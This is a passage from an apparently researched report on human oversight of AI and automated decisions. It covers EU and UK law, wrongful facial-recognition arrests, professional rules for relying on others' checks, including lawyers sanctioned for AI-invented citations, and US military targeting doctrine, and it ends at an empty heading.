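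The benefits office would therefore have to appoint overseers, but it could largely decide how they work. Neither article limits how many drafts a caseworker may review in a day, although the EDPS checklist suggests that employers should set such a limit. Neither article requires anyone to read every draft, so an office might comply by inspecting a sample if the risks were low enough. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), is stricter in a non-binding guide, recommending that a person validate each action of a high-risk system in most cases, even when the volume is high.

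*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says that the clause on automation bias appears to be the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It argues that the clause places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as motivation and the organisation of work. Even if a provider put a clear warning on every draft, the office could still expect forty approvals in a morning. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the word "Verify" on every instruction made no measurable difference to Skitka's students. An authority enforcing the clause would have trouble proving that bias had occurred, because many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare them with.

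### Two people for a biometric match

The exception to this flexible approach is remote biometric identification, in which software compares a face or another physical trait with a database to work out who someone is. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

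EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the requirement on the grounds that it would be disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, and the ones where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, makes the check easier to satisfy. Under the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically.

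An operator who has just seen the software propose a match is poorly placed to judge it independently. The second person may look at the same two photographs, so a blurred image could mislead them both. Article 14(5) doesn't specify what evidence the two people should consult, and a log records only that they both pressed "confirm".

Under Article 26(10), police who are exempt from the two-person check still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from software that searches recorded material. They also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, to use such software in a targeted search for a suspect, unless they are using it to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

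### When the duties start

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new starting dates.

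| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including public benefits, hiring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

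The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, including copies sold later. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A private lender that bought one in 2029 would apparently have no duty under the Act to assign anyone to oversee it. A public benefits office would have to comply by August 2030, whichever system it had bought.

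The same regulation weakened a more general duty that already applied. Organisations using any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate requirement still applies to high-risk systems, whose overseers must have training and competence.

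### Whether a person took part in the decision

European data-protection law has covered automated decisions throughout this delay. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

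The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process. If a caseworker takes a real part in each refusal, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the claimant cannot use it to demand a further review. To discourage abuse of this, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data-protection authorities, wrote in 2018 guidance that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

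In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's action counted as the decision, there would be a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender would be responsible for a decision based on a score that only the agency could explain.

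After SCHUFA, a bank can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But a high rate of agreement alone can't show that a lender relied too much on the score, because a lender who studied each application carefully would also usually agree with an accurate score. Applications where the score was poor but the rest of the file was good would be more revealing.

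Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if an organisation makes it without "meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The rules are also more permissive, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, calls the change a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

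A British lender can now let software refuse loans by itself in most cases, provided that it tells applicants and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Lenders have less reason to employ someone just to sign off on the software's decisions, since they no longer need a signature to make those decisions lawful. But a person now checks a refusal mainly when the applicant asks, and applicants who don't realise that a refusal was wrong are unlikely to ask.

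The new law doesn't define "meaningful". *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* points out that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against the lender, much as it did in SCHUFA. A parallel provision on police data, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now contains the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects. Ministers can also specify kinds of case that do or do not pass the test.

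Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that the human reviewer must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Even a consistent standard of this kind would concern what reviewers do and are allowed to do, so a caseworker could meet it by reading every file and having full authority to overturn drafts, yet still miss most of the wrong ones.

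### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Many US police departments have their own rule that a facial-recognition match is only a lead, and that officers need other evidence before making an arrest. Officers have often ignored it. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post's MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The reporters counted at least eight people wrongly arrested after a match. Basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos would probably have cleared most of them.

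More cases have since become public. Any count is a minimum, because police often don't disclose that they used the software. It is also of little use for estimating how often matches are wrong, since nobody has published the total number of searches.

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams while investigating a delivery man who had exposed himself to a woman. Software had picked out Williams as one of several possible matches for a blurry video image, and the woman identified him when detectives then showed her his photograph in a line-up. The New York Times reported in August that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and that his phone's location placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

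The line-up was not an independent check on the software's match. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles an offender closely enough to fool a witness. A database of 10 million photographs would contain about 100 such people, and the software is designed to find them. A witness who then picks one of them out only confirms the resemblance that the software already found. The height and the phone data were independent evidence, and both pointed to someone else.

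Detroit police accepted a stricter rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. They may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence before they can put the person in a line-up. This rule would have protected Trevis Williams better than the EU's two-person check, because two officers comparing the same blurry image with the same photograph might both have seen a resemblance.

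### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice from algorithms, reject good advice, and get little help from explanations.

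Green concludes that the policies can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. An agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, so a system that might otherwise be unacceptable goes into use. If the system causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the person who approved the output, not on the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it.

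The argument holds even if people catch some errors. Suppose an agency buys a system that gets 1,000 of 10,000 drafts wrong, expecting caseworkers to catch all but 200 of the errors. If they catch only 34%, as the dermatology physicians did with CORA, 660 wrong drafts go out. The agency might not have bought the system if it had known this.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that overseers may defer too much, or lack the time and knowledge to challenge a system. They still think oversight seems preferable to none, at least from a regulator's point of view. That is true only if overseers correct more errors than they introduce, and people working with AI have often done worse than the AI alone.

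They also give reasons for oversight that have less to do with accuracy. One is accountability, because a person can be liable for a decision and an AI system cannot. This argument does little to answer Green's point about misplaced blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm.

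The argument from empathy is harder to dismiss. In its example, a teacher learns that a struggling student is caring for siblings at home and offers extra time. We can learn little about this kind of judgment from experiments on detecting errors, because the system's data never included the relevant fact. But the teacher has to talk to the student to learn it, and for caseworkers to have the same advantage, a benefits office would have to give them time to talk to claimants.

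Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight as more than approving single outputs. Other staff can monitor results over weeks and have the system retrained or redesigned. If a caseworker misses an error in one draft, a colleague might still notice that refusals in one region have doubled. The experiments that support Green's case mostly tested people on one output at a time, so they are weaker evidence against this kind of monitoring.

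Green's proposal would leave people in decisions but require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. The AI Act, by contrast, requires deployers to assign competent overseers but not to publish how many errors those overseers catch.

### Testing the overseers

An auditor could check compliance with a list of yes-or-no items. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples, such as whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. Such a list is easy to use, but an office could satisfy every item while its staff caught hardly any errors.

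As an alternative to checklists, Langer and colleagues discuss having overseers monitor the system for a set period and measuring whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. This produces direct evidence but requires expertise that small companies rarely have. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Some errors also have no agreed definition. A tester can plant a wrong date in a draft, but people who disagree about what fairness requires will also disagree about which drafts are unfair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives an unclear result.

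AESIA's guide describes a "forced error" mode for such tests, which would make the system produce deliberate mistakes. The provider would build it in, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the right range. The mode would work only in a test environment, to keep false outputs away from real cases. That makes it safer than the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose for live work, but people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

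A convincing test needs many drafts. If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so the office would do better to plant 100. To be confident that caseworkers overturn fewer than 1% of good drafts, the office would also need to include about 300 of them and find that none were overturned.

At ten minutes each, those 400 drafts would take 67 hours to review. That is too much for one caseworker, but 20 caseworkers could do it in about three and a half hours each. The office would then have a reasonable estimate for the team as a whole, but it would not know which caseworkers were missing the errors, because each would have had only about five to catch.

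## When a professional may rely on someone else's check

A benefits office can plant errors to learn how many mistakes its caseworkers catch, but a more senior person still has to decide whether to accept their work without repeating it. People who release medicines, audit companies, sit on boards or sign court filings face the same decision, and their professions have written rules about it. Most of these rules are older than current AI, and regulators and courts are now applying them to it.

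### Releasing a batch of medicine

Before a batch of medicine can go on sale in the European Union, a specialist called a Qualified Person must certify that the manufacturer made and checked it according to good manufacturing practice and the product's marketing authorisation. Several factories in different countries may have worked on one batch. In the 2001 version of *Annex 16*, which governs certification, the European Commission accepted that one person usually can't follow every stage closely and may have to rely on others.

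The current version, the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), requires the Qualified Person to personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national duties, and that a register records the certification. The Qualified Person is also responsible for another 21 points, including test results, factory audits and the source of the ingredients, but may delegate these to trained staff or outside firms if there is "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

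The rules on imported medicines illustrate what such assurance involves. An imported batch normally needs a full set of tests inside the EU, unless the EU has agreed to recognise the exporting country's controls. The samples may come from the foreign factory, but heat or delay on the journey could spoil the medicine after sampling. The manufacturer must therefore audit the factory and compare samples taken there with samples taken after arrival. It must then keep testing random samples after arrival, and treat any unexpected result as a possible defect.

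Several Qualified Persons can share responsibility for a batch, each confirming certain steps. They must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who judges the effect of any departure from the approved process.

The US Food and Drug Administration's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) shows what can happen without this kind of assurance. The company, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors told the company that it should have validated its manufacturing process before selling anything. It replied that it hadn't known, because the AI agent never mentioned the requirement. The company had also accepted its suppliers' test certificates without periodically checking that the results were reliable.

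The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again, the FDA will require an authorised person in its quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. That person would need to know the regulations well enough to notice when the agent's work leaves one out.

### Europe's draft rules on AI in medicine factories

*Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, is a draft set of rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it in 2025. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column published by Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026, reports that the text drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. The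 EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date.

Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory has to know how well its staff perform now. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of defective vials. If a model catches 85 out of 100 in a test, its true rate could still be as low as 77%, which would be worse than the inspectors' rate. Catching 255 out of 300 would be just enough to rule out a decline. The draft also calls for enough test data on each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. It bars people who have seen the test data from training the model, unless they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it.

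A factory may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. But it must then write down that person's responsibilities and monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For critical work with a lightly tested model, the person may have to review every output. The factory therefore has to show that human review is working, which few of the laws on AI require.

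Even a consistent reviewer can miss a pattern. The consultant's column describes a company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, with the quality team approving each rating. Every rating looked plausible. Months later, a site-by-site review of the results showed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words that the ratings depended on seldom appeared. If a tenth of a site's deviations were normally high-risk, the chance of seeing none in 40 would be about 1.5%, so a running count of each site's high-risk ratings could have exposed the fault quite early.

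The draft excludes language models, and any other model that can give different outputs for the same input, from critical work. Such models are harder to test, and after a failure investigators may not be able to reproduce it. But human inspectors are inconsistent too, and the draft's remedy for that is to monitor them. The exclusion may not last. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in mid-2026 where the agency asked experts how the rules could accommodate these models, how much human oversight they would still need, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

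### Using other people's work in an audit

External auditors of US listed companies often have to judge a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. A typical control is a rule that a second employee must approve each payment. The company's internal auditors may already have tested this control. The PCAOB, the board that oversees the external auditors, lets them use such work under its standard *AS 2201*, including tests by other employees or by firms that management has hired.

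How much of someone else's work auditors may use depends on that person's competence and objectivity. Competence means having the knowledge to do the task well, and objectivity means being able to do it impartially and honestly. Being strong in one doesn't make up for being weak in the other. In the benefits office, an engineer employed by the AI system's supplier might understand the system better than anyone but have a strong interest in a good result. A temporary worker might have no such interest but know nothing about benefits law. By the auditors' standard, the head of the office shouldn't rely on either of them to test the drafts.

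As the risk attached to a control rises, auditors must do more of the testing themselves, however good the other tester is. They don't need to test a control at all if its failure couldn't lead to a material error in the accounts.

The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* warns lead auditors against assuming that all the firms in an international network do work of the same quality. The lead auditor remains responsible for the whole audit, so a shared brand name isn't enough reason to accept another firm's work.

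These tests are hard to apply to software. A company could have an AI system test its controls and offer the results to the auditor. The system has no financial stake in the results, but management chose it, wrote its instructions and decided which records it would see, so the auditor would have to judge management's objectivity too. US standards give little specific guidance. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, notes that recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't cover AI specifically, and that firms assume the existing standards permit AI with proper validation.

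Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone further, issuing what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four sources of confidence in an AI's output: the design of the system, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. How much to do under each is a matter of professional judgment, so a firm could review fewer outputs if it had tested the system more thoroughly, much as in the draft for medicines. Whatever the mix, the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit's quality, as the law firm RPC points out in *The risks and rewards of AI*.

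### What company directors must read

Directors meet perhaps once a month and depend on what managers and advisers tell them. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

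The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not studied the merger agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this wasn't a report they could rely on. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways to overcome the protection, such as showing that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised.

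An Australian court was stricter about reliance on others for one document, the 2007 accounts of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. The accounts classified about 2 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term and left out large guarantees that the group had given after the end of the financial year. The directors argued that they were entitled to rely on the managers who had prepared the accounts and on PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had audited them.

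In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton ruled that each director had to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he already knew. Board papers had told the directors that some debts would soon fall due, so they didn't need accounting expertise to question a balance sheet that showed those debts as long-term. Middleton also rejected the volume of paperwork as an excuse, because a board can control how much information it receives. The court declared that the directors had broken the law, but it did not fine the non-executive directors.

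The two approaches are closer than they look, because Australian law also lets directors rely on staff and experts if they assess the advice independently. The *Healey* ruling concerns accounts that the law requires directors themselves to approve. An auditor's check of those accounts adds to the directors' own reading but can't replace it.

An AI system probably can't be an adviser under section 141(e), which refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person" with expertise. A director who followed a chatbot's answer would have trouble showing reliance on a person. More likely, an officer would present a report that an AI largely wrote. The director could rely on the officer, though a court might doubt the director's good faith if everyone on the board knew that the officer never checked such reports. Under the *Healey* ruling, an AI summary would not be a substitute for reading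 the accounts, since it could easily omit the note that showed when the debts fell due.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises US lawyers on generative AI. As Williams explains, the amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts first compares the tool's summaries of a few with the originals. If those are accurate, the lawyer does not need to read all the rest.

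The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts are enough to check. If the lawyer checks 20 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean up to 140 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. Testing by other people is of limited help. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, but such figures apply only to the versions and tasks the researchers tested. New York's court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is accurate enough for a given task.

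Citations are different because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a federal case in California, the two large law firms representing the plaintiff, Ellis George and K&L Gates, failed to check the citations in a brief. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, had asked for the brief on whether State Farm, an insurer, could withhold certain documents.

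A lawyer at Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to produce an outline, which contained invented material. He sent it to K&L Gates without saying that AI had helped write it. The lawyers there didn't ask, and they worked its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm looked up the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

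Wilner couldn't find those two cases and asked about them. K&L Gates removed them and sent a revised brief, which still contained about six other AI-generated errors and didn't disclose that anyone had used AI. Wilner learned the full story only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. He wrote that the citations had initially persuaded, or at least interested, him and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He threw out the brief, refused to order State Farm to hand over the documents, and made the two firms pay about $31,000. At three minutes each, looking up all 27 citations would have taken less than an hour and a half.

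The K&L Gates lawyers relied on a colleague, which is normal practice, but they did not know what he had checked. A written division of the work, such as Qualified People must have, would have required someone to state who was responsible for the citations. Their second mistake is harder to excuse. After Wilner's question they knew the research was unreliable, yet they corrected only the errors he had pointed out.

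Courts have also punished lawyers who signed documents that someone else had prepared with AI. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a federal filing can't delegate the duty to make sure it is sound. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer filed motions citing nine cases, eight of which an AI tool had made up. The judge fined him $3,000 and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on motions they hadn't read. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The judge didn't sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about the risk.

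Even opposing lawyers may have to check the quotations in a brief. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It refused to award costs to the other side, partly because that side hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

The New York courts' policy on AI in filings took effect in June 2026 and includes a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under the rule, anyone who files a document must independently ensure that it contains no invented cases or statutes, and by signing it, they certify that they reviewed it. Williams notes that the rule applies equally to people without a lawyer, who may have no training and no legal database.

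### Conditions for relying on another check

| Who signs | What they must do themselves | What they may accept from others | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Ensure that certification is lawful and on record | Tests, factory audits and other checks on the batch | Continuing assurance that reliance is well founded |
| US auditor | Form the opinion, and do more of the testing where risk is high | Tests of controls by company staff and others | Competence and objectivity |
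| Company director | In Australia, read and understand the accounts | Reports from officers and experts | Good faith and reasonable belief in their competence |
| US lawyer | Make sure that cited authorities exist | An AI tool's results on suitable tasks | A reasonable basis, such as earlier testing |

All four professions require a reason to think that whoever did the work was competent at that particular task. An AI system can meet this condition because an organisation can test it on hundreds of cases, which it could rarely do with a human expert. Someone has to be responsible for repeating the test when the model or the work changes, as the work did at the packaging site.

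Objectivity is harder to establish. An AI system has no career to protect, but it may reflect the interests of the people who supplied or configured it. The auditors' standard deals with the honesty of individuals, so it also doesn't cover the risk that a second AI system will miss the same errors as the first.

People also need to know what a check covered and when to stop relying on it. A competent colleague can say "I haven't looked up the citations" and will usually speak up if a task is beyond them, but an AI system may not. Purolea's agent never mentioned the need for validation, and the rating tool at the packaging site gave no sign that the work was unfamiliar. The draft Annex 22 suggests that a model could mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low, but this works only if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

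An AI system also can't lose a licence or pay a fine. Such penalties are partly meant to keep people careful, and that purpose may matter less for software, which doesn't become careless late in the day. But penalties also give professionals a reason to refuse to sign. If nobody who could refuse has looked at a draft, the office has only the system's test record to rely on.

In practice, these rules allow professionals to rely on an AI much as a laboratory relies on a set of scales. The laboratory tests the scales for a defined use, keeps testing them, and names a person who must take them out of service when they become inaccurate. These safeguards are a reasonable basis for accepting an AI's calculation of a weekly payment, but a weak one for accepting its finding that a claimant left a job voluntarily, because such a finding is much harder to test.

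### Who gets the blame

Investigators can see from a signature whom to hold responsible, but that person may have had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, published in 2019, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

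One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

Responsibility is often shared more evenly than the phrase suggests. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver could have prevented the death, so she was more than a scapegoat, but prosecutors charged only her, not the company. She later pleaded guilty to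 endangerment.

Elish's theory concerns how other people assign blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible overseers themselves feel. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, and had seven seconds to choose an action each time. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated who was morally responsible.

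People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more, and felt they had less influence on the outcome and less understanding of it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. All the groups held the developer about equally responsible. The results for the AI's responsibility are unclear, because the abstract reports no change while the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

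In the earlier videos, people also made better decisions when they were restricted to one action, but not when they were left with two or four. An organisation may therefore have to choose between better results and an overseer who feels responsible for them. Participants could reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, so the power to refuse did little to make the single option a real choice. They were volunteers in a simulation and nobody was hurt, so professionals who could lose their licence might feel differently.

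Faas and colleagues also warn that designers could exploit the result by adding a second, useless option so that overseers keep feeling responsible. A benefits office could do this unintentionally. If caseworkers must either approve a draft or write a long justification for rejecting it, and forty drafts are due by noon, approval is the only practical choice.

Some of the professional rules extend responsibility beyond the individual professional. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person answers for certifying each batch, but the company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety and quality. In *Lacey*, Wilner made the two law firms pay and chose not to punish the individual lawyers. A firm that has to pay for citation errors has a reason to give its staff time to look up citations.

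## How armed forces divide the checking of a target

A commander who approves an air strike relies on other people's work as heavily as a Qualified Person or a company director does. Analysts identify the site, a lawyer reviews the plan, and the crew that fires may never see what it hits. For US forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out who does what. Commanders follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

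Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 Pentagon officials approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets. The new text is not public, so the 2018 edition is the latest one outsiders can study.

### From a database record to a strike

Suppose planners want to destroy a fuel depot on the edge of a town because it supplies an enemy missile unit. The depot doesn't move and the planners have weeks, so they treat it as a planned target. It goes through six phases, some of which can overlap.

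In the first phase, the joint force commander sets the objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides who else may validate targets or approve the final list. These choices affect how much inspection the depot will get in later phases.

Most of the checking happens in the second phase, target development. The depot probably already has a record in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency manages. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on developing targets, only accounts with a particular code can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of this database. Anyone else who spots a mistake has to send a request for an authorised producer to review. The restriction keeps out careless edits but can delay corrections.

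A target developer then opens an electronic folder on the depot and works out what it does for the enemy, which parts are critical and how quickly the enemy could replace them. An analyst draws the depot's outline on an overhead image, following the wall or fence. Much of this work is new, but the pictures in the folder carry the name and category code from the database, so a wrong category in the database would reappear at the top of each picture.

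The next step, vetting, is optional. Intelligence agencies review whether the site matches its description in the target folder, and raise other concerns about attacking it. The National Security Agency, for example, can use its vote to warn about the intelligence a strike would sacrifice. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily have misidentified, or that may have civilian as well as military uses. Vetting everything would strain the agencies and leave less time for the risky cases. The agencies' answers don't bind the commander, and the agencies take on none of the risk of the strike.

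This is a form of triage, and it can fail as triage does elsewhere. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate targets are misidentified in the database. The commander selects the 200 that look riskiest and sends them for vetting. These include 12 of the 20, and the agencies catch 10 of those. The other 10 go forward, 8 of them without vetting. A former barracks that now houses a clinic could easily be among the 8, because nobody has a reason to worry about a target listed as a barracks.

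Validation follows vetting. A board compares each candidate target with the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force. Vetting checks whether a site really is a fuel depot, for example, and validation checks whether the force may attack it if it is. A wrongly classified site can therefore pass validation even if the board applies every rule correctly. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but the list can protect a clinic only if somebody has added it. Aftergood (2016) notes in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* that the instruction warns, in bold type, that poor diligence in target development can have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

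In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon, and trained and certified analysts estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. These analysts make their own study of the surroundings, though they take some inputs from others, such as population tables from a Department of Energy laboratory. An analyst who believes the site holds only fuel will look for civilians in the surrounding houses but not in the site itself. If concerns about collateral damage exceed criteria set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

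The instruction, much like airlines, requires identifiable checkers for the exact point of impact. The picture that shows the point must identify the analyst who measured the coordinates and the one responsible for quality control, and give the date of the image. But these checks concern where the weapon will land. The picture can still misstate what happens inside a building, even if it gives the height of the roof to a tenth of a foot.

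A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lawyer can object to a strike, but the commander decides whether to carry it out. Lawyers take part at every level of command, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. It argues that a legal review won't expose the error if it starts from an outdated classification.

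In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes the list of targets. Staff condense the long target folders into briefs, so the commander is likely to see a summary of the depot and little of the evidence behind it. The commander has to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians, but relies on other people for the facts about both. Under the doctrine, intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

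In the fifth phase, a unit plans the mission and fires. For planned targets, according to the doctrine, the late steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can also lead to a change or cancellation. How much the crew can inspect depends on the weapon. A pilot with a camera might see patients at the gate, but sailors who launch a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away have only coordinates. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage, which can improve later strikes but not this one.

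Many people have worked on the depot as a target by now, but few of them had current evidence of what it was. If eight people each had an independent 70% chance of noticing that the depot had become a clinic, all eight would miss it about once in 15,000 cases. If only the target developer and the pilot look at fresh evidence, they both miss it 9% of the time. With a cruise missile and no vetting, only the developer looks at fresh evidence, and the chance of missing the change is 30%.

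### Targets that appear without warning

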